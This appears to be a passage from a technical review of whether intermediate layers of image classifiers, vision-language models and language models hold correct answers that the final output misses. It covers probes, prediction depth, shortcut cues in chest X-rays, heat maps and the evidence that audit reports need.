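If the correct class ranks third among 1,000, the score is 1 − 2/1,000 = 0.998. The average score rose with depth in all the models tested.

In the last block of the vision transformer ViT-B/32, at least one patch token ranked the correct class first in 95.6% of the images, while the model's accuracy was 81.7%. So in at least 13.9% of the images, or 76% of the errors, some token ranked the correct class first but the model's output was wrong. In the five other models with published figures, this minimum share of errors ranges from 67% to 91%.

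These shares are much higher than the 39% for VGG-16, but they depend on an oracle that picks the right token. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into patches of 32 by 32 has 49 tokens, which can yield up to 49 different classes. Vilas and colleagues ruled out chance by comparing the result with that of a network with random weights. As with internal classifiers, a stricter test would compare the tokens' classes with the same number of top-ranked classes from the network's output. Tokens on different objects also tend to yield different classes, so photographs with several objects probably raise the shares.

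In the models with a class token, the network doesn't use the patch tokens after the last block, so a correct class found there has no effect on its answer. One model has no class token and averages the patch tokens before the final classifier. Because each class score is a weighted sum, the score of the average token is the average of the tokens' scores, apart from any rescaling. Suppose the correct class is "impala", and its scores at three tokens are 5, 1 and 1, while "ibex" scores 3 at all three. "Impala" ranks first at the first token, but the averages are 2.3 for "impala" and 3 for "ibex", so the network answers "ibex". This model has the largest gap, with the correct class recoverable for 98.5% of images against an accuracy of 84.1%.

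Vilas and colleagues also trained linear probes on ViT-B/32, one for each token position and layer. The probes often classified inner-layer tokens more accurately than the final classifier's weights did. But when the researchers removed tokens in order of probe score, the scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the network's accuracy, while an importance measure based on the final classifier's weights did. This is direct evidence that a probe on an image classifier can read a class from information the network hardly uses.

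They report averages for each block, so their results don't show how often the class token itself predicts the correct class at one block but not at a later one. That count would be the closest equivalent of destructive overthinking.

### Questions about pictures

A vision-language model answers written questions about images. It usually consists of a vision encoder, a language model and a small network, called a projector, that converts the encoder's output into tokens the language model can process. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared such models' answers with direct readouts of their encoders. They paired four encoders with the same language model and kept the encoders' weights fixed, so both methods started from identical visual representations.

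In three of the six tasks, one image has a marked point and a second image has four lettered points, and the model must name the matching letter. The readout picks the lettered point whose hidden representation has the highest cosine similarity to that of the marked point. The other tasks are choosing the nearer of two objects (depth), matching the style of a painting, and finding the picture that shows a different object from the rest. Only the depth readout involved training. Fu and colleagues also tested the models with a blank image to measure how well they did without visual information. The table shows their results averaged over the four encoders.

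| Task | Readout of the encoder | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 43% | 28% | 31% |
| Matching points in two views of a scene | 68% | 22% | 24% |
| Matching parts with the same function | 33% | 16% | 16% |
| Nearer of two objects | 86% | 64% | 61% |
| Art style | 73% | 51% | 44% |
| Finding the different object | 54% | 32% | 31% |

In most tasks, the full model did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. Their readouts still worked on the visual tokens after the projector and through most of the language model, though performance sometimes dropped sharply in its last layer. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped only a little. They also fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples per task, adjusting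 the same number of parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest gains in most tasks, so they identify it as the bottleneck.

However, the readout's task is easier than the model's. The researchers specify which points to compare and how, whereas the language model must find the letters in the picture and interpret the question. *DepthLM*, a study of distance estimation, supports this objection. It attributes the bottleneck to identifying the pixel in question and to differences between cameras, and reports that fine-tuning on text answers made a vision-language model comparable with pure vision models. The language model is also not always the weak part. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, by Takishita, Gala and colleagues, found that it can make up for weak visual features.

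Fu and colleagues' figures are also averages over questions, so they don't show that the readout was right on the questions the model got wrong. Zou and Marttinen (2026) examined those cases in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*. They asked models which of two objects was closer when misleading cues, such as a distant object that looked larger, pointed to the wrong one. When the model answered wrongly, the correct order could still be decoded from the objects' visual representations. Strengthening this depth signal could correct the answer without changing the model's weights or using the true depths. An intervention of this kind, which the VGG-16 experiments lack, shows that the model can use the signal once it is strong enough.

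Other work from 2026 suggests a similar gap in different tasks. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) probed each layer of four models' vision modules to study how they judge the slant of a textured surface, and attributes the failure to the interface between vision and language. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy in several model families by masking the image to highlight the regions that deep layers attended to.

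### Misleading examples in a prompt

Kaya and colleagues' idea of overthinking has a counterpart in language models. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models several short labeled texts, then a new text to label. The labels were all correct in some prompts and consistently swapped in others, so that every positive review, for instance, was labeled negative. Halawi and colleagues read the intermediate layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final layer to an earlier hidden representation. Vilas and colleagues used a similar method on images.

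Accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the prompt had right or wrong labels. From a "critical layer" onward, it rose with right labels and fell with wrong ones. The table shows average accuracy over 14 datasets, with and without the later layers.

| Model | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, late layers removed | Right labels, full model | Right labels, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
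| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's improvement is clear in this table. But stopping at a suitable layer also beat using every layer in the other eight models tested, and in Llama 2 it did so on all 14 datasets.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to five of GPT-J's attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens the model draws on. These heads attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and make those labels more probable. Switching them off reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones by 39% on average, while switching off five random heads barely reduced it. The false examples affect GPT-J much as the white square affected the backdoored VGG-16.

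Consistently swapped labels in a prompt could be read as an instruction to swap labels, in which case the model's answer may not be a mistake. That can't be the whole explanation, because stopping early also helped when the labels were random and there was no rule to follow. But the researchers provoked these errors, and the results are averages, so we can't tell from them how often an earlier layer had the right answer when the model made an ordinary mistake.

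### Picking from a model's own answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied ordinary mistakes by training a linear probe to predict from a model's hidden representations whether its answer was correct. The probe worked best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions answered by Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe's AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on output probabilities.

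They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This hardly improved accuracy where the model was usually right anyway, but raised it by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, such as those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one. So a model can keep giving a wrong answer while a probe on its hidden representations scores the right one higher.

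The probe can only choose a right answer that appears in at least one of the model's outputs. On tasks unlike those they were trained on, the probes rarely did better than output probabilities, which suggests that they had learned something specific to each kind of question and not a general signal of truth.

### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define hidden knowledge precisely enough to measure it. For a question q, they take every pair of a correct answer a and a plausible wrong answer b. A scoring function S gives each answer a number, and the model's knowledge by that score is the share of pairs in the right order:

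K(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs).

The full definition averages this over different phrasings of the question. An external score may use only the probabilities the model gives to its output tokens, while an internal score may also use hidden representations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if, for some internal score T,

average K(T) > highest average K(S) of any external score S + Δ,

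where Δ is a margin that excludes insignificant differences. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 for a fact if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Probe |
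|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, although it gives even the best answer a probability below one half. This still counts as perfect knowledge because the definition used here depends only on how the answers are ranked.

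Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions. They generated 1,000 answers per question, added the true answer if it was missing, and had another language model mark every answer. The probe beat every external score they tried, for every model and type of fact. The average relative gap was 40%, but ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 7.2% of the questions, the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the right answer a probability below 1%, but the probe still ranked it above all the wrong ones.

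The researchers took care that the probe could not learn the tested facts in training. But it could have learned to favour answers the model tends to produce, because its correct training examples were the model's default answers and its wrong ones came from more random sampling. That preference can't explain the 7.2%, where the model almost never produces the right answer.

The comparison with "any" external score is less convincing. Gekhman and colleagues tried only three such scores and used them unchanged, while the probe was trained on labelled answers. A predictor trained on the output probabilities would be a fairer comparison. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with noisy image labels, such a predictor closed almost half of the gap between softmax confidence and the probes.

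The practical gain was also modest. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% from choosing the most probable answer. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the true answer was added to the candidates, but that requires already knowing the true answer.

### The definition applied to an image classifier

With one correct class among C, there are C − 1 pairs per image. If a readout ranks the correct class in position r, then K = (C − r)/(C − 1), which is almost the same as Vilas and colleagues' identifiability. Here is an invented case with three photographs and five classes:

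| Photograph | Rank in the output | K, output | Rank in the probe | K, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Toaster | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Swing | 5 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.75 |
| **Average** | | **0.58** | | **0.83** |

The first two photographs alone would show no hidden knowledge, because the probe gains on the lion what it loses on the toaster. Adding the swing reveals hidden knowledge, although neither readout classifies it correctly. So a layer can have hidden knowledge by this definition even if the probe doesn't classify more images correctly, and fully recovering some images isn't enough to establish it.

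The stricter K* gives a different result because it is 1 only if the correct class ranks first. Its average is therefore accuracy, which is one in three for both readouts here. By K*, an intermediate layer holds hidden knowledge only if a readout of it has higher accuracy over all images than the final classifier. Among Kaya and colleagues' frozen networks on Tiny ImageNet, only VGG-16 had such a layer, with a readout 0.7 points more accurate than the final classifier.

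K would need some adjustment for ImageNet. If the correct class ranks fifth among 1,000, K is already 0.996, because most wrong classes are implausible. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the wrong answers mainly from the model's own output. For a classifier, one could compute K using only the wrong classes among the output's top ten or twenty.

Dharmaretnam and Fyshe's 1 vs. 2 test falls well short of this standard. It uses one pair per image, and the output always ranks that pair in the wrong order. The output's K is therefore zero, so even a coin flip, with a K of 0.5, would appear to reveal hidden knowledge. To meet the definition, they would have had to include the correctly classified images, compare the correct class with many wrong ones, and test the layer against the output's ranking instead of against chance.

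### A fixed list of answers

For both image classifiers and language models, the comparison that matters is between a probe and a readout of the model's output, which often explains much of what the probe finds. But an image classifier scores every class each time it runs, so the correct class always has a rank. A language model has no such list of scored answers, so researchers have to generate candidates, and a right answer may not appear even in 1,000 attempts.

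Orgad and colleagues' best probe and Gekhman and colleagues' probe also differ from the image readouts because they use hidden representations that the model computed after processing a proposed answer. The right answer was already in the input, and the model may recognize it without having been able to produce it. VGG-16 receives only the photograph, so a readout of its layers has to get the class from the image. The claim about images is that an earlier layer had the answer and later layers overrode it, and a gap between recognizing and producing an answer doesn't imply that. Halawi and colleagues' experiment is closer to this claim because they read the layers of the same run that gave the wrong output.

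Researchers could compare answer formats directly in a vision-language model by showing it an ImageNet photograph and asking it to name the object freely, choose from a list of classes, or judge whether a single proposed class is correct. If a probe's advantage over the model's output shrank when the model was given a list, that part of the gap would be due to the open-ended format.

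## What can an auditor learn from where an error arises?

An auditor can track the correct class from layer to layer and see where another class scores higher. A wrong label, a misleading background and an unfamiliar kind of object can all lead to the same wrong answer, but they need different fixes. A confusion score can only mark the answer as doubtful, while a record of each layer's predictions might also help the auditor find the cause.

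### Prediction depth

One such record is prediction depth, which Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur introduced in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021). At several points between the input and the output, they find the 30 training images whose hidden representations are most similar to that of the image being classified, and take the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the first layer from which this label always matches the network's final prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

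In this invented example, a photograph of an ostrich has the label "bird", but the network classifies it as "deer". The table shows how many of the 30 neighbours have each label.

| Readout after | Bird | Deer | Horse | Other | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 9 | 8 | 6 | 7 | Bird |
| Layer 1 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 5 | Bird |
| Layer 2 | 17 | 8 | 3 | 2 | Bird |
| Layer 3 | 15 | 13 | 1 | 1 | Bird |
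| Layer 4 | 11 | 17 | 2 | 0 | Deer |
| Layer 5 | 4 | 25 | 1 | 0 | Deer |
| Output | 1 | 29 | 0 | 0 | Deer |

The prediction depth is 4, because the readout gives "deer" from layer 4 onwards but "bird" at layer 3. The vote at layer 3 was close, though. If two of the birds among the neighbours had been deer, the depth would have been 3, so an auditor shouldn't read much into the exact layer.

Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks for each combination of three architectures and four datasets of small images, leaving out a different random tenth of the training images each time. Predictions with a low depth were more often correct, and networks with different training runs agreed on them more often. Each image also had two average depths, one from the networks that had trained on it and one from those that hadn't. Baldock and colleagues used the two depths to distinguish easy images from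 three kinds of difficult ones:

| Depth when left out | Depth when trained on | Kind of image | Birds in CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds flying against a blue sky |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

Images like the ostriches are the most relevant to recovery because, when the network hasn't trained on them, they resemble their own class in the early layers and another class in the later ones. For the 100 CIFAR-10 images that best fitted this description, the full ResNet-18 was right 25% of the time, compared with 98% for the nearest-neighbour readout after layer 4.

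Much of this gap comes from how Baldock and colleagues chose the images. A low depth when an image is in the training set means its neighbours share its label from an early layer, and a high depth when it is left out means the early readouts disagree with the final answer. Images that meet both conditions tend to have a correct early readout and a wrong final answer. Baldock and colleagues also used the labels to choose the images, so the result doesn't show how to find such images among new photographs.

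An auditor also usually has only one trained network. The auditor can use it to measure the depth of a new image immediately, but measuring the other depth would require adding the image and its label to the training data and training again. The four kinds are therefore easier to use in research than in an audit.

### Four patterns

With a single network, an auditor can still compare the readouts with the label. If every layer gives the same class and it differs from the label, the label is the first thing to check, because mislabelled images often produce this pattern. If the label is right, the photograph probably resembles another class, as the flying birds resemble aeroplanes, and more training images of that kind may help. The auditor can't tell these cases apart from the readouts alone. Baldock and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to filter out wrong labels fairly, since a filter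 may also remove valid images that only look mislabelled.

When Baldock and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, readouts from early layers still put many of the relabelled images in their original class, while readouts from later layers gave the false label. An auditor who finds the same shift in a training image has good reason to have someone check its label.

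In the ostrich example, the correct class leads in the early layers but isn't the final prediction. If it still leads in the last hidden representation, the final classifier is the most likely source of the error. An auditor could then try retraining that layer on more balanced data, which takes fairly little compute, as the Waterbirds experiments showed. If the lead disappears earlier, the repair may have to include some of the later layers. But an early lead doesn't establish that the network had identified the bird, because the neighbours' labels come from people and the early match could depend on colour or background.

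Two classes may also have similar scores throughout the network, or swap first place several times. This may happen because the photograph shows two objects or because the classes look alike. Accepting both labels would solve the first problem, and more training examples of the two classes might help with the second. An auditor can learn little from the layer at which one class takes the final lead. Baldock and colleagues found that predictions settled in late layers depend strongly on the training images and the random seed, so another training run could easily reverse the result.

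If the correct class never ranks first and the readouts move from one wrong class to another, the photograph may be damaged or show a rare variety of the object. Baldock and colleagues found that networks process these two cases similarly, although more training images would help only with the rare variety. The auditor should also record the correct class's rank at each layer, since it might be a close second throughout.

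### Misleading cues in medical images

A low prediction depth can also mean that the network uses an easy but irrelevant cue. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes an earlier test of this idea by Boland and others. They trained one classifier on ordinary images and another on images where artificial marks always accompanied one class, then checked whether the marks lowered the average prediction depth. The method needs a dataset without the cue for comparison, and they had tried it only with artificial marks.

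The depth at which a network uses a cue may also depend on the kind of cue. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) attached linear probes to networks that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They measured confidence as the distance between a probe's probability and 0.5. When faint noise over the whole image accompanied the disease in training, confidence was unusually high in the earliest layers. When the cue was a small square, confidence didn't rise much until the later layers.

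They then tried to repair the intermediate layers. They trained a "teacher" network on a fifth of the data, without the artificial cue, and trained the main network to match the teacher's probes at each layer as well as its final output. To measure the bias, they compared how often the network detected the disease when the cue pointed to the right answer and when it pointed to the wrong one. The table shows the difference between these two rates for a cue that always accompanied one class in training.

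| Artificial cue | Ordinary training | With the teacher | Trained without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Square in a fixed place | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Boland and colleagues report that matching the intermediate layers reduced bias significantly more than matching the final output alone. But the teacher's clean data is difficult to assemble if nobody knows what the misleading cue is.

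Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, used the same approach to audit MedCLIP, a published model trained on medical images and text. They froze its ResNet-50 image network, attached 17 linear probes and looked for cues that occur in real X-rays. One is the chest drain, a tube used to treat a collapsed lung, so a network can learn to recognize the treatment instead of the disease.

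In one dataset, confidence stayed low until the thirteenth of sixteen blocks and then rose, mostly for patients with a collapsed lung. Among patients without a collapsed lung, confidence was higher if the image showed a drain. Pedersen and colleagues interpret the late rise as a sign of a localized cue, because Boland and colleagues' artificial squares also took effect late. But a late rise could also come from real features of the disease that take many layers to detect.

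In a second dataset, confidence rose as early as the third block, which might indicate noise from a particular scanner. However, one of the two scanners had only four test images with a collapsed lung, and its images also had an "R" printed in a corner. Pedersen and colleagues therefore couldn't tell which kind of cue caused the rise. There may have been no cue, because only 0.4% of the images in this dataset showed the disease. A probe that gave every patient a probability of 0.004 would have a confidence of 0.496, close to the maximum of 0.5, without using the image.

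Some of the audit's clearest findings came from looking at the images. Three of the five that Pedersen and colleagues inspected showed a drain despite the automatic label "no drain". They also found a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases. Errors like these also affect the probes' results, since the comparison between patients with and without drains relies on the labels.

Both studies average over groups of patients. A brief search found no audit from 2025 or 2026 that followed individual misclassified images through the layers of a medical classifier.

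### Heat maps of a disagreement

Heat maps might show which part of a photograph led to the wrong answer. Kaya and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a common method that highlights the areas that most influence a class's score. In the banana photograph, the first internal classifier relied on the fruit's general shape, while the final classifier relied on the details that led it to label the image "ice cream".

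The examples were chosen from the 46 images that only the first internal classifier got right, about 1% of the network's errors. An early layer may respond to general shape and a late layer to detail in any photograph, so these maps need to be compared with the same maps for correctly classified images.

Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Failure*, compared misclassified ImageNet photographs with the training images of their correct class. They used only the last convolutional layer, so their method can't show where in the network an error began. For each filter n, they multiplied its output by the gradient of the class score and averaged over all positions, which gives the filter's importance αₙ. A filter is "surprised" if its importance is above the 99.9th percentile for training images of the class, and "expecting" if it is below the 0.1th percentile. They also averaged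 the differences from the class's mean values μₙ over all N filters:

β = (1/N) Σₙ (αₙ − μₙ).

β was negative for 87% of VGG-16's errors and 90% of ResNet-50's, compared with 46% and 48% of their correct answers. Hartley and colleagues conclude that most images fail because they lack the features the network expects, not because something else in the picture overpowers them.

But β is almost the same as the score of the correct class. ResNet-50's final classifier takes a weighted sum of the averaged maps, so the importance values add up to the class score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. Hartley and colleagues found rank correlations between the two of 0.998 for VGG-16 and 0.999 for ResNet-50 within each class. So the result mostly means that the correct class tends to have a low score when the network misclassifies an image, which is unsurprising.

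Their attempt to correct errors is more informative because it changes the image. They divided each photograph into small regions, found the regions that most affected the filter with the most surprising activation, and covered them with the average colour. This corrected 5,116 of VGG-16's errors, or about 36%. Covering the regions that mattered most across all filters corrected 4,554, or about 32%.

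These totals count an image if any of 44 combinations of region size and number of covered regions corrected it. The best single combination corrected 1,459 errors (about 10%) with the surprised filter and 1,180 (about 8%) with all filters. Choosing the filter and checking the answer both require knowing the correct class. Covering random regions would have been a useful further control.

The visual explanations are based on far fewer images. Hartley and colleagues show three photographs with surprised filters and four with expecting ones. One shows a Gila monster, a type of lizard, on red ground. The expecting filter responded to light-coloured ground in the training images, and the network gave the right answer after the researchers edited the ground to white. This is good evidence about one photograph, and it suggests adding training images with other backgrounds to repair the error.

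Neither Kaya and colleagues nor Hartley and colleagues report testing whether their displays help people find faults. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of ordinary heat maps and found that the maps sometimes helped, but often made no difference or made people do worse. When the task was to understand the model, for example by predicting its answers, the benefits were usually limited to images the model got wrong, which is somewhat encouraging for audits.

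Visual explanations can be of limited benefit. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, gave 150 online workers misclassified images with their correct labels and asked them to pick the network's wrong answer. Visual explanations lowered the workers' accuracy by roughly 10%. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people predicted a network's output better with heat maps, but they were still right only 60.7% of the time.

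*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) also suggests that explanations such as heat maps can reveal a misleading cue that people already suspect but are less effective for an unexpected one. To test heat maps of disagreement, researchers could plant a cue in a network, give some auditors the maps from two layers and others only the final map, and count how many in each group find it.

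### What an audit report may claim

The claims in an audit report should depend on the tests behind them. Each row of the table below requires more evidence than the one before.

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A readout gives the correct class for some misclassified images | This readout recovers a stated share of the errors at this layer |
| It recovers more than the controls do | The layer has evidence for the correct class beyond what the controls explain |
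| Changing one layer or image region restores the correct class, but a similar change elsewhere doesn't | That layer or region contributed to these errors |
| A repair reduces errors on new images | The repair works for this kind of error, with a stated number of new mistakes |

For the ostrich, the neighbours' votes support only the first claim. If covering the grass changed the answer to "bird" and covering an equal area of sky didn't, the auditor could claim that the grass contributed to this error. Testing whether a repair would help with other ostriches would require new photographs.

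The report should also give enough detail for readers to judge the controls:

- how many errors the auditor tested, how they chose them, and what the readout did on correctly classified images
- the type of readout, its training data, and every layer they tried, including those where it failed
- the results of the same readout on raw pixels and on an untrained copy of the network
- the results of a separately trained network of equal accuracy, and the rank of the correct class in the original output
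- who checked the labels, and whether they knew which answer came from which readout

A failed readout does not prove that the information is absent, and this applies to the null results for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 in Dharmaretnam's thesis. Baldock and colleagues found that after VGG-16's first convolution, a linear probe could already separate all the CIFAR-10 training images by class, while nearest neighbours misclassified many of them. The linear probe may have partly memorized those images, but the classes were still separable at that layer.

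Small samples cause the same problem. If 5% of a network's errors could be recovered from a layer, an auditor who tested 30 errors would find no recoveries 21% of the time. The auditor should report the range of recovery rates that fits the result. With no recoveries in 30 errors, a rate of up to about 10% is still plausible.

A readout can find information that the network doesn't use, so recovering the correct class doesn't show that the network had identified the image correctly. For example, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* examined networks that outline the heart in medical scans. A classifier could tell Black from White patients from the networks' hidden representations with about 95% accuracy, whatever the racial mix of the training data. The paper calls this encoding of race only a likely cause of the networks' uneven performance, and an auditor should be equally careful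 with a recovered class.

These tests require different levels of access. With only the class scores, an auditor can check labels, see where the correct class ranks, cover parts of an image and compare the network with another. Probes need the hidden representations, and prediction depth needs those plus the training images and their labels. Grad-CAM needs gradients, while changing a layer or retraining the final classifier requires the weights. A developer who won't release the weights could run these tests for the auditor. The auditor should then choose the images, layers and settings in advance, so that the developer can't report only the favourable results.
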